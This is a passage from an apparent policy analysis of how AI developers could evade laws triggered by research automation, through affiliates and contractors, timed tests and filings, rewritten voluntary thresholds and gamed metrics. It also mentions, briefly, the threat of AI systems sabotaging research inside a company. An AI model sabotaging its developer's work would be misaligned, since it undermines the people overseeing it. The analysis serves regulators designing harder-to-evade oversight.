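The method works only if fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, and if those companies verify who their customers are and report large workloads to one another or to a regulator. At the time of writing, they did so only in part. Customers must also want to finish within about 18 months, because the method is meant only to delay a hidden run until it is obsolete.

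They identify one case in which the method fails, when training is spread over separate sites that exchange almost no data. The experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, cut that exchange about 500-fold, but on only 32 chips and for models far smaller than the leading ones. That gap may have narrowed since.

Seferis and Fist make a good case by reasoning through scenarios, but they did not test the method on records of real training runs, and they note that the available datasets do not represent work on the largest models. The method also relies on a provider that is independent of the customer, so a developer that owned its data centres would be keeping the records on itself.

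A bigger limitation for a research automation trigger is that the method is designed to detect training. Training a large model is conspicuous because it needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Research agents mostly run as many small jobs that need little contact with one another, so the jobs can be spread across data centres. A regulator could therefore find every hidden training run and still not know how much research a developer's agents do.

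Adding up a customer's workloads also requires knowing who the customer is. If two companies with different names each rent half of the computing, the total is right only if whoever adds them up knows that the companies belong together.

### When another company does the work

Suppose AI systems lead 60 of a laboratory's 100 tasks, and the threshold is 50 percent. If the developer sends 21 of the AI-led tasks to a contractor, AI leads 39 of the remaining 79, or just over 49 percent. The contractor's agents may do the same work with the same tools, but the developer is now under the threshold. The contractor's share might be 100 percent, but the contractor could easily be too small for the law to cover.

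Lawmakers can use several tests to decide which companies' work counts toward a developer's total. Under an ownership test, a company is included if the developer owns a fixed share of it, usually half. Under a control test, it is included if the developer can direct its decisions by any means. A spending test measures how much the developer pays for research, wherever it takes place and whatever the developer's relationship to the company doing it. The table gives the likely result for each kind of arrangement.

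| Who does the work | Ownership test | Control test | Spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Counts | Counts | Counts if the law adds up the whole group |
| Joint venture with two equal owners | Counts if the threshold is "at least half", not if it is "more than half" | Unclear, since each owner can block the other | Counts what each owner pays in, if the law treats that as research spending |
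| Independent contractor | Does not count | Usually does not count | Counts if payments to contractors are included |
| Cloud partner with an exclusive contract | Does not count | Usually does not count | Counts only what the developer pays the partner |
| Company in which the developer has a minority stake | Does not count | Depends on its other influence | Depends on whether investment counts as research spending |

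Competition authorities have examined such arrangements among AI companies, because merger law also depends on whether one firm controls another. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight deals that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all the deals fell outside merger law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, but concluded that this fell short of control. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, was its exclusive supplier of computing, held an exclusive licence to its intellectual property and had informal access to its governance. The authority gave particular weight to signs that OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft, such as new investors and a revised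 contract that let it build data centres with other partners. In October 2025 the two companies restructured their relationship again, and Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27 percent. An ownership test set at 50 percent would not capture a stake of that size.

The same authority found no relevant merger in Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Brazil's authority did order a review of Microsoft's acquisition of some of the assets of Inflection, an AI company. The deal was below the revenue thresholds for mandatory notification, but the authority had discretion to review deals below them, and it judged that this one resembled an ordinary acquisition in substance. Vaithyanathan's opinion article doesn't show that these companies chose their arrangements to avoid review, but it reports that advisory firms increasingly describe deal structure as a way to manage merger-control risk.

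Merger law protects competition, and its tests cover whether a deal changes who controls a company, so a trigger would not have to copy them. But "affiliate" in an AI law usually depends on control as well. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward the $500 million threshold for its heaviest duties. Suppose a large technology company owned 27 percent of a new laboratory with $100 million in revenue, supplied all its chips and had a licence to everything it invented. If a court found that the company did not control the laboratory, the company's revenue would not count, and the laboratory would stay well under the threshold even if its agents did nearly all of its research.

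A looser test would cover more of these relationships, but it would also cover ordinary investors, such as a pension fund that buys shares in five AI companies but doesn't direct research at any of them. Vaithyanathan acknowledges this problem and thinks regulators would need new kinds of evidence to distinguish these relationships from ordinary investment.

Counting a group of companies together can also help a developer stay below a threshold. Suppose the laboratory with 60 AI-led tasks out of 100 belongs to a corporation with an older research division, where AI leads only 10 of 50 tasks. Across the group, AI leads 70 of 150 tasks, or 47 percent. A developer could lower its figure under a group-wide count by buying or keeping a less automated division, or under a company-by-company count by moving its automated work into a separate company. To block both, a law would have to measure each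 company and the whole group, and apply the higher figure.

### Triggers that follow the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these difficulties by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration, and that lawmakers could count computing costs alone or combine spending with a model threshold.

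Under a rule like this, OpenAI's shift from Astra to other models would not affect whether the company was covered. Neither would distillation, a move to inference or a new name for an old model, as long as the company still spent the money on research. Payments to contractors would probably count too, since the sample definition covers any activity intended to develop or train advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the trigger to need less frequent updates, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies.

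Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several companies. One that spends $1.6 billion a year could run two sister companies that each spend $800 million. They reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this before. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners (piercing the corporate veil). American labour law can treat companies that operate as one enterprise as a single employer, and banking regulators use tests of common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such tools would work even better here, because an attempt to evade the rule would be obvious among so few developers.

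This answers the objection well for sister companies, and much less well for the partnerships that competition authorities examined. Those authorities easily noticed Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. The British authority described it in detail but found no control, because its legal test required more than influence. Avoidance is easier to see when developers are few and famous, but a regulator can act only if the arrangement meets the legal definition.

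A spending trigger, like the compute and revenue thresholds in current laws, doesn't show how much of a company's research is automated, so the law would still need a separate measure of that. But the trigger could determine which companies must measure and report, which would remove much of the incentive to move work between models.

### Swaps without guarantees

The clearest precedent for moving work to foreign affiliates comes from banks' trade in swaps, which are agreements to exchange payments, such as fixed interest for variable interest. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought the swaps market under US regulation, partly to make another bailout less likely. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) then had to decide how far the rules would apply abroad.

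Its July 2013 guidance made the rules for a US bank's foreign affiliate depend on whether the bank guaranteed the affiliate's swaps. A guaranteed affiliate faced much the same rules as an overseas branch, while one without a guarantee faced less scrutiny, as Treasury & Risk's *Are Banks Evading U.S. Trading Rules* (2014) explained. Banks therefore began to withdraw their guarantees. Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* named Bank of America and Citigroup, and reported that the affiliates were mainly in London. Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* reported that one large US bank had removed the guarantee from its documents with around 20 foreign dealers.

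The banks' trade association, Sifma, denied that this was a trick. According to Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Argues Against Regulatory Reach Overseas* (2014), it argued that the parents had given up their liability without replacing the guarantees with other support, and that the affiliates had their own capital and local supervisors. If so, the banks had made a real change that reduced the risk to the United States. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee took the opposite view in *Regulating Cross-Border Swaps Transactions of US Banking Affiliates* (2015) and called on the CFTC to close what it considered a loophole. The disagreement came down to whether a large bank would let its London affiliate fail when it had no legal duty to save it, which no document could settle in advance.

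The CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, thought risk could return to the parent even without an explicit guarantee. According to Fox Business, he wanted the rules to cover any foreign unit whose results the US parent included in its financial statements. That test would have been much harder to avoid, because a bank can delete a guarantee from a contract but would generally have to give up control of an affiliate to take it out of its accounts. For a time, the regulator planned to use both tests. *Double standards*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, described a proposal under which affiliates without guarantees would have to follow US collateral rules for some swaps but not the other US swap rules.

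The gap was well known but hard to close. According to a critical statement published by the CFTC, the commission's later final rule defined a guarantee even more narrowly, so banks could arrange financing that brought the risk back to the US parent without the rules applying again. The statement also says the rule dropped safeguards against banks using foreign affiliates to evade Dodd-Frank.

The parallel for AI is a trigger that depends on a fact the developer can change by editing a contract. A law might cover only models that a developer "owns", research done "by" the developer, or work in a particular country. The developer could then have a foreign subsidiary own the model and license it back, which would cost little more than the legal fees.

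### Export controls on subsidiaries

The United States has tried to solve a similar problem in export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Until 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, unless the bureau listed them too. The bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the bureau dropped this standard because listed companies could set up new foreign companies to get round the restrictions, and it had to keep issuing new rules to add them by name.

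The new rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities, directly or through other companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, stakes are added together, so a company is covered if two listed firms own 30 and 20 percent of it. Exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and can be liable for a mistake even if they were not at fault.

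The rule was in effect for about six weeks before the government suspended it for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule is due to return on that date unless the government acts again. Because the rule has applied so briefly, it offers little evidence on whether an ownership test works against companies that want to avoid it.

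The rule's weak point is that it depends on ownership. A listed company could reduce its stake in a business to 49 percent, keep its seats on the board and still run it. The bureau treats such ties as a warning sign that calls for more checks, but they do not automatically bring the business under the rule. The wording of the ownership threshold also matters. According to Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*, Anthropic decided shortly before the rule came out to cut ties with companies more than 50 percent owned by a Chinese parent. If a listed Chinese firm owned exactly half of a joint venture, the bureau's rule would cover the venture, but Anthropic's policy, as Axios describes it, would not.

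The ownership test's great advantage is that an outsider can check it without judging anyone's influence. It still takes work, and industry representatives told Axios that American firms could get tied up in ownership records. That burden should be much lighter for a research automation trigger, which would cover far fewer companies than export control does and could require developers to disclose their affiliates.

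The bureau has since used a different connection, the location of the customer's headquarters. A November 2026 rule covers customers who use advanced chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, wherever the chips are, the rule requires a licence for those in data centres that provide significant computing to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China and certain other countries. The rule also adds licence requirements for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips would be diverted through them. An AI trigger could likewise depend on where a developer has its headquarters, so that renting computing abroad would not avoid it. But it would not cover a developer whose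 parent company was already abroad, and a developer that found the rule burdensome enough could move its headquarters.

### What it costs to split a laboratory

Banks could withdraw guarantees cheaply because their traders kept working as before. Splitting up AI research would be harder. In the worked example, a developer saves $80 million a year by moving its automated research to another company. If it spends $10 billion a year on research, a 0.8 percent loss in efficiency would cancel that saving.

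Losses of that size are plausible because, as OpenAI points out, a failure at any step of the research can hold up all the others. Two companies with separate managers, separate code and a contract between them would have more such failures, and the people who understood both halves would spend time on the contract instead of the research.

The other company would also need the developer's best models. Giving it a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would give thieves another place to steal them from. OpenAI did the opposite in August and confined Astra to more secure environments. The developer could instead let the other company use the model remotely, which would protect the weights but leave a record of every task on the developer's own servers.

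Secrecy also discourages outsourcing. A company that redacts an outside assessment to protect its research from competitors, as Anthropic did with METR's, would hesitate to give its research plans to an independent contractor. Yet AI developers accept some exposure in return for money and chips. Vaithyanathan observes that a computing supplier can learn about a laboratory's technical plans and usage from billing the laboratory and having access to its board.

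Work is easiest to move to a wholly owned subsidiary, which can share staff, weights and secrets freely with the developer, but almost any affiliate test will count the subsidiary. Few tests would count a fully independent company, though moving work there is hardest. Between these extremes, a minority stake, a long contract and an exclusive licence can give a developer most of what it wants without legal control. Microsoft and OpenAI worked together this way for years, although they had to renegotiate the terms repeatedly.

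The costs also depend on what the trigger requires. Suppose the developer must wait 60 days before using a new model in its research, and the model makes research 30 percent more productive. The wait costs about 5 percent of a year's output, or nearly $500 million for the same developer. Moving the research to an uncovered company would then be worthwhile unless the split reduced efficiency by almost 4 percent. Keeping the loss below that would still be difficult, but a determined management might expect to succeed.

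Automation will probably make it easier to split work between companies. Moving a research team to another company takes months, and some researchers will refuse to go. But a developer can start agents under another company's account in an afternoon and have them send back code and written results for its own staff to use. The human work, which is the hardest to move, can stay at the original company.

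In some cases, a laboratory could avoid the count without moving any work. Critics of the banks reported that staff in the United States had arranged some swaps that the banks then assigned to affiliates abroad. A laboratory could likewise put its agents' computing bills and software licences in the name of a foreign affiliate while the same researchers kept directing the agents from the same offices. It would lose no efficiency and expose no secrets. A rule based on who instructs the agents would catch this arrangement, but one based on which company pays for them would miss it.

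## Timing tests and disclosures, and rewriting the threshold

Every trigger takes effect on some date, such as the day a test result comes in, the day a model goes on sale or the last day of a reporting period. A developer that keeps all its research in-house and counts it honestly can still gain by choosing that date. It can also rewrite the threshold if the threshold is set in its own policy.

### Choosing the day

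Compliance with the invented law costs $200 million a year, or about $550,000 a day. If the obligations begin when a formal test shows that AI does half the research, a developer that expects such a result can save about $49 million by delaying the test 90 days, and it needs only a plausible reason. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy, and explained that the delay had helped staff bring out the model's abilities. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to avoid a threshold, and it reported the lapse itself, but a developer that wanted to postpone its obligations could give the same explanation.

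A developer can also dip below the threshold only while automation is being measured. Suppose the law measures it only in the last two weeks of December. A laboratory at 60 percent could have its staff take back enough work to get just under 50 percent for those two weeks. In the worked example, staying there all year would cost $200 million, so two weeks would cost about $7.7 million. The laboratory's average for the year would still be almost 60 percent. The dip would cost less than compliance at every level of automation, though only slightly less for a laboratory where AI did everything, which would spend about $192 million. The real cost would probably be lower, because the agents could do some of the postponed work in January.

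Large banks do something similar at the end of the year. American rules adopted in 2015 require the largest banks to hold extra capital based on a score for their size, complexity and ties to other institutions. Most of the score depends on figures for 31 December. Each step of 100 points generally adds half a percentage point to the surcharge, or $7.5 billion of capital for a bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Economists at the Federal Reserve found in 2020 that these banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter, mainly by cutting the face value of their derivatives contracts. The banks reported their positions truthfully, but those positions were unusually small on 31 December. Averaging the figures over the whole year would remove most of the benefit of a temporary cut.

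How a developer labels a release can also affect when it reports safety tests. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card, the document in which developers report their safety tests. Google's view was that an experimental release did not need a card yet. It published a six-page card in mid-April, about three weeks after people had started using the model and two months before the model became generally available in June. Google was following voluntary commitments, and there is no public evidence that it chose the label to gain time. Other developers have not used such labels this way. Anthropic, for example, published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, including the awkward survey results, even though it called the model a preview.

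### Models that stay inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law treat AI systems that a company uses only internally. It finds that these systems can escape oversight because the rules are unclear about which internal uses count, because assessments happen at fixed points while the systems keep changing, and because regulators cannot see which systems exist.

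Under California and New York law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party. A preview for outside customers therefore counts as deployment whatever the developer calls it, but a model that only employees use does not require a public transparency report. Both laws still require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and to review those assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could run a thousand research agents for months and claim it was only a trial.

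The EU AI Act exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but it also counts a company's own use as putting a system into service. An agent that does a laboratory's research could therefore count as either exempt research or a system in service. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights from covered developers, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A developer could break the disclosure requirement for years without officials knowing there was anything to request.

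Fixed assessments work poorly for systems that a company updates constantly. The EU code requires a new assessment when a developer has reason to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, but the developer decides whether that has happened. Suppose a developer updates its agents every week and treats any change of less than five percentage points in AI's share of research as immaterial. If each update adds one point, the share rises by 12 points in 12 weeks without any single update triggering a new assessment.

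Kwon and Casper read the legal texts closely, but they do not document a company using these gaps to avoid a rule. Deployment can also be hard to date when no one is trying to avoid a rule. A team may begin by trying out an agent and gradually come to depend on it, without anyone deciding on a particular day to deploy it.

These gaps matter more for a research automation trigger than for most AI rules, because the research happens before release. A rule that takes effect at release would apply only after the model had helped build its successor, and would never apply to a model kept inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That may well have been the safe choice for the public, but under a release-based trigger it would also exempt the model, however much research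 the model did.

OpenAI requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before the company offers it to customers. Internal deployment means that employees use the model for practical work, while the research stage includes using models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. An agent that runs AI experiments in a sandbox might therefore still be at the research stage. OpenAI has safeguards for both stages, but a law that copied only the term "internal deployment" could miss much of the research it was meant to cover.

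### Quarterly reports

California and New York come closest to regular oversight of internal models. Kwon and Casper note that both states require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the state's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, although a developer can agree on another reasonable schedule with the regulator.

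A developer that starts using a powerful model for research on 1 January could report it on 30 April, 119 days later, and be on time. If it starts on 31 March, it has only 30 days, so a developer that wanted the most time would start just after a quarter began. Under the proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model, so the regulator could learn of the model after that waiting period would have ended.

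A regulator would also learn little about automation from the summaries. They describe risk assessments without the underlying data, neither state can independently verify them, and neither law requires developers to report what share of research AI systems do. New York, unlike California, requires large developers to register, so the state at least knows whom to ask.

Reporting late could also be cheap. According to Legal 500, New York can charge $1,000 a day for certain filing failures and up to $1 million for a first violation of some other duties. If the daily charge applied to a report that triggered the invented law, a developer that filed 90 days late would pay $90,000 and save $49 million. Even the $1 million penalty would be small compared with those savings.

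Anthropic's voluntary rules have similar gaps. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Until July 2026, each report had to cover models up to the day of publication. Now it covers them up to a "coverage date" that can be 30 days earlier. Anthropic said this would let staff write more thorough reports without adding recent changes at short notice. But a model that employees start using the day after the coverage date might not be covered in a report for up to seven months.

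Two other rules limit this delay. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also explain in its next report how it decided to use such models between reports. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so a developer that wanted more time could delay the determination.

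A developer can also report sooner than it has to. In August 2026, before it had a final result, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra. It said it had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. A developer that wanted to delay could have spent those weeks gathering evidence in private. But the disclosure concerned hacking, where outsiders urgently need to prepare. Developers may be less forthcoming about research automation, because their competitors would like to know about it.

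### How Anthropic's commitments changed

The most direct way to avoid a voluntary threshold is to replace it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public record of such changes. The company publishes old versions and a changelog, so outsiders can compare the wording.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help) but none for research automation. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

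In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It also turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further testing instead of stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought that replication abilities at the original level required those safeguards. In March 2025, it split the AI development threshold into a lower and a higher one. The table compares the wording in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025, with that in version 3.0, from 24 February 2026.

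| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | None |
| Higher threshold | Two average years of growth in effective computing, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| If Anthropic is unsure | It acts as though the model has crossed | The threshold applies once Anthropic determines that a model meets it |
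| If safeguards are not ready | It pauses training of comparable or stronger models | It delays if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and it must catch up |
| If a rival crosses without safeguards | It may lower its own, and must acknowledge the overall risk | It makes no commitment to match its industry-wide recommendations alone |

A footnote in the older policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk from its own models and press the US government to regulate.

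Version 3.0 made the exception the default. Under the old wording, Anthropic would stop unless it could point to a reckless competitor. Under the new wording, it promises to stop only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case for its safety. Developers rarely know that much about one another, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information, so uncertainty about competitors now counts against a pause, when it used to count in favour of one.

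Version 3.0 also changed the effect of uncertainty about a model. Under the old rule, a model counted as having crossed the threshold if the developer could not show that it was below. By early 2026, Anthropic's tests could no longer show that a model was below the lower threshold. Under version 3.0, a developer in the same position could say that it had made no determination.

Version 3.0 also added requirements that Anthropic publish regular risk reports and safety goals, and that it get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if its case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and only had to share it with those bodies.

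### Revisions since February

Anthropic has reworded the research automation threshold at least twice since version 3.0. In April 2026 it specified that doubling researcher productivity does not cross the threshold. Its reason was sound, but the change excluded the only reading of the threshold that Anthropic's own survey on Opus 4.6 might have satisfied, since the median respondent had reported a doubling. Anthropic called the change minor on its website but referred to "some substantive changes" in its changelog.

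In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not apply if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year, but would now rise by only 5 without AI because new computing power had become harder to get. If AI keeps the rate at 10, it has doubled the pace of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as a crossing because the overall rate has not increased. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady trend is not a strong reason to expect acceleration.

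This is a reasonable way to define acceleration. It is less useful to someone who worries that people will stop understanding the research, because AI could be doing most of the work while the index rises at its usual rate. A lawmaker with that concern would need a separate measure of how much of the research AI does.

The numbers behind the threshold also changed, though less than they seem to have. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that effective computing had grown about 35 times a year, from 4.2 times more computing, 2.8 times more efficient algorithms and a threefold gain from post-training improvements. Two years at that rate would multiply effective computing by roughly 1,000. Anthropic's current example uses 9 times for a normal year and 81 times for a year at double the pace. Most of the difference comes from leaving out the post-training gains. Without them, the old estimates would be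 about 12 and 138 times.

The choice of baseline matters more. The 2025 version compared progress with the average from 2018 to 2024. The current version requires progress at double both the fastest pre-automation rate and the expected rate, which is usually a higher bar.

Weakening the safeguards that a threshold requires can have the same effect as raising the threshold. The lower research threshold in the 2025 policy required ASL-3 security, which was meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process model weights, from the attackers this standard had to stop. Eight days later it activated the standard for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from automated research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging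 work inside the company, which did not depend on stolen weights. That may be right, but the exclusion also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

### When a rival lacks safeguards

OpenAI's policy also lets its requirements depend on competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that, after an April 2025 update, OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model above "medium risk". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists conditions for such a change. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

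This clause is narrower than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's applies only if a rival has released something, while Anthropic's promise to delay lapses if Anthropic merely lacks clear evidence that it is ahead. The release of a hacking tool or a chatbot is easy to check, but the requirement doesn't fit research automation well, because a rival's automated research takes place out of sight. A company might suspect that a competitor had automated its laboratory without safeguards, but be unable to confirm it. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has complained that it has to make costly safety decisions, such as its pause in training, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

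Clauses like these can also trigger each other. If one developer relaxes its safeguards because it believes a rival has done so, the rival can cite that decision and relax its own, and both would have followed their published policies. Outsiders could at least see this happening if developers announced each change publicly, as OpenAI promises to do.

The wording of OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement also leaves room for delay. One of the two signs of a "Critical" level in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that OpenAI can sustain this pace "for several months". At five times the 2024 pace, three months bring 15 months of progress and seven months bring almost three years. An online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the threshold therefore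 comes too late, and that OpenAI has not specified how long "several months" is or what counts as a generation. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators.

The critique gives too little weight to the other sign, an AI agent better than human research scientists, which could appear before progress speeds up. Under the critique's proposed replacement, OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that a model's METR time horizon had passed two months. But nobody could currently tell when a model had reached two months, because METR's tasks take people a day at most, and METR could not produce a robust estimate even for GPT-5.6 Sol.

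OpenAI also left the consequences of a "Critical" rating to be written later. The framework requires the company to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. A developer in that position has to write the rules when delay hurts it most. This is roughly what happened with cyber abilities. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

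### Why developers rewrite thresholds

Companies have good reasons to revise their policies. Anthropic wrote its first thresholds before anyone had measured research automation, and the staff survey on Opus 4.6 showed that they were hard to apply. Anthropic concedes that the current threshold has also "proven difficult to operationalize." Tests go out of date even faster than definitions. Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. A company that had to keep its original wording might be left with a rule that no longer measured anything.

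The argument about competitors is more controversial. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but any company in a race would say the same, and the argument becomes more persuasive the more a company would lose by pausing. Anthropic changed its commitment in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged in February had not yet arisen.

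OpenAI's leaders now propose industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grows, InfoCom reports. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Adjustable limits make sense if an independent body adjusts them, but if developers do it, the limits would have the same weakness as the companies' own policies.

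### Learning or retreat

One way to judge revisions is by whether they loosen or tighten a rule, since correcting bad wording should sometimes make the rule stricter. Anthropic's record is mixed. In April 2026 it made oversight stricter by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. In July it narrowed the research threshold and began sharing fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, but it also began to require public disclosure of each redaction. However, the changes to the research threshold itself have mostly made a crossing less likely. The main exception is the test of whether models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, which provides a second way to cross.

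A single update can tighten some rules and loosen others, so a useful test is whether any known result would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The removal of the lower threshold in February comes closest to failing this test, since Anthropic had called Opus 4.6 a grey area. Little was lost in practice, because that threshold required security that Anthropic already had and a sabotage report that it published anyway. The change to the pause commitment was more serious, because it affected what would happen at the higher threshold, where stopping would be a much greater sacrifice.

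The July revision does better on this test. It excludes steady or slowing progress, but METR later found an overall acceleration at Anthropic, so the company could not use the exclusion to show that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

A rule change also deserves more suspicion when the company is close to crossing the threshold. Version 3.0 took effect 14 days after Anthropic said that ruling out the lower threshold was becoming increasingly difficult. But developers often discover that a threshold is vague only when a model gets close to it, so timing alone can't show that a company was retreating from its commitment. A company could avoid the suspicion by applying the old rule to its current model and the new one only to later models.

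The best evidence is whether the company keeps publishing results that outsiders can compare with the old rule. In its April survey, Anthropic still asked whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, although that threshold was gone from its policy, and it published the answers so readers could apply the old wording themselves. OpenAI also applied its existing framework to Astra while redrafting that framework, and declared that the model had crossed the threshold. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's rewrite made the rule stricter or looser. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the November post describe stronger safeguards, but judging the change for research automation would require comparing the new self-improvement threshold with the old one.

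State law helps somewhat with such comparisons. Kwon and Casper note that large developers in California and New York must publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, and Legal 500 adds that New York requires a justification. A developer could therefore act under a new threshold for up to a month before the public learned of it. Anthropic promises to publish changes by the day they take effect. Neither state's publication rule requires a developer to report how its latest model would have fared under the old wording. Without that result, readers can see that a threshold has moved but not whether a model was about to cross it.

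## Which automation metrics are hardest to manipulate

A developer can move almost any measure of research automation if it spends enough, so a regulator needs to know each metric's manipulation cost, which is what a firm must spend or risk to move the metric by one unit without changing the work. A regulator that combines several metrics should give less weight to those with low manipulation costs, and less still to those that are much less costly for some firms to move than for others.

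Uneven bias is harder for a regulator to correct than uniform bias. If every developer understated its automation by 10 points, the regulator could recover the true figures by adding 10 points to each report. If one developer understates by 2 points and another by 25, adding the average leaves both figures wrong, and the regulator may rank the two developers in the wrong order.

The weight a trigger gives a metric affects how much firms manipulate it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study settings in which data become less informative as decisions depend on them more. They conclude that a decision-maker should commit in advance to giving such data less weight than their apparent accuracy would justify.

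Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when employees have several tasks, strong rewards for the tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from those it can't, so weaker rewards may work better. By the same logic, a trigger based only on the share of tasks AI leads would encourage developers to log more human reviews but give them no reason to review carefully.

### Choosing weights for two signals

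Suppose a regulator estimates a developer's automation level by taking a weighted average of the developer's own count of AI-led tasks and an estimate based on computing bills. If nobody manipulates either signal, the task count has a typical error (standard deviation) of 4 points and the billing estimate has one of 8 points. These numbers are invented.

Developers shift each signal in proportion to its weight, because they benefit more from shifting a signal with more weight. Some are better at this than others, and at full weight the standard deviation of the shift across developers would be 20 points for the task count and 2 points for the billing estimate. The regulator knows the average shift and subtracts it, and all errors are independent.

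If the task count has weight *w*, the billing estimate has weight 1 − *w*, and the squared error of the combined index is:

16*w*² + 64(1 − *w*)² + 400*w*⁴ + 4(1 − *w*)⁴

The terms with 16 and 64 come from honest error, and those with 400 and 4 come from manipulation. The manipulation terms contain fourth powers because a signal's weight determines both how far developers shift the signal and how much that shift moves the index.

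| Weight on the task count | Error if nobody manipulates | Error with manipulation |
|---|---|---|
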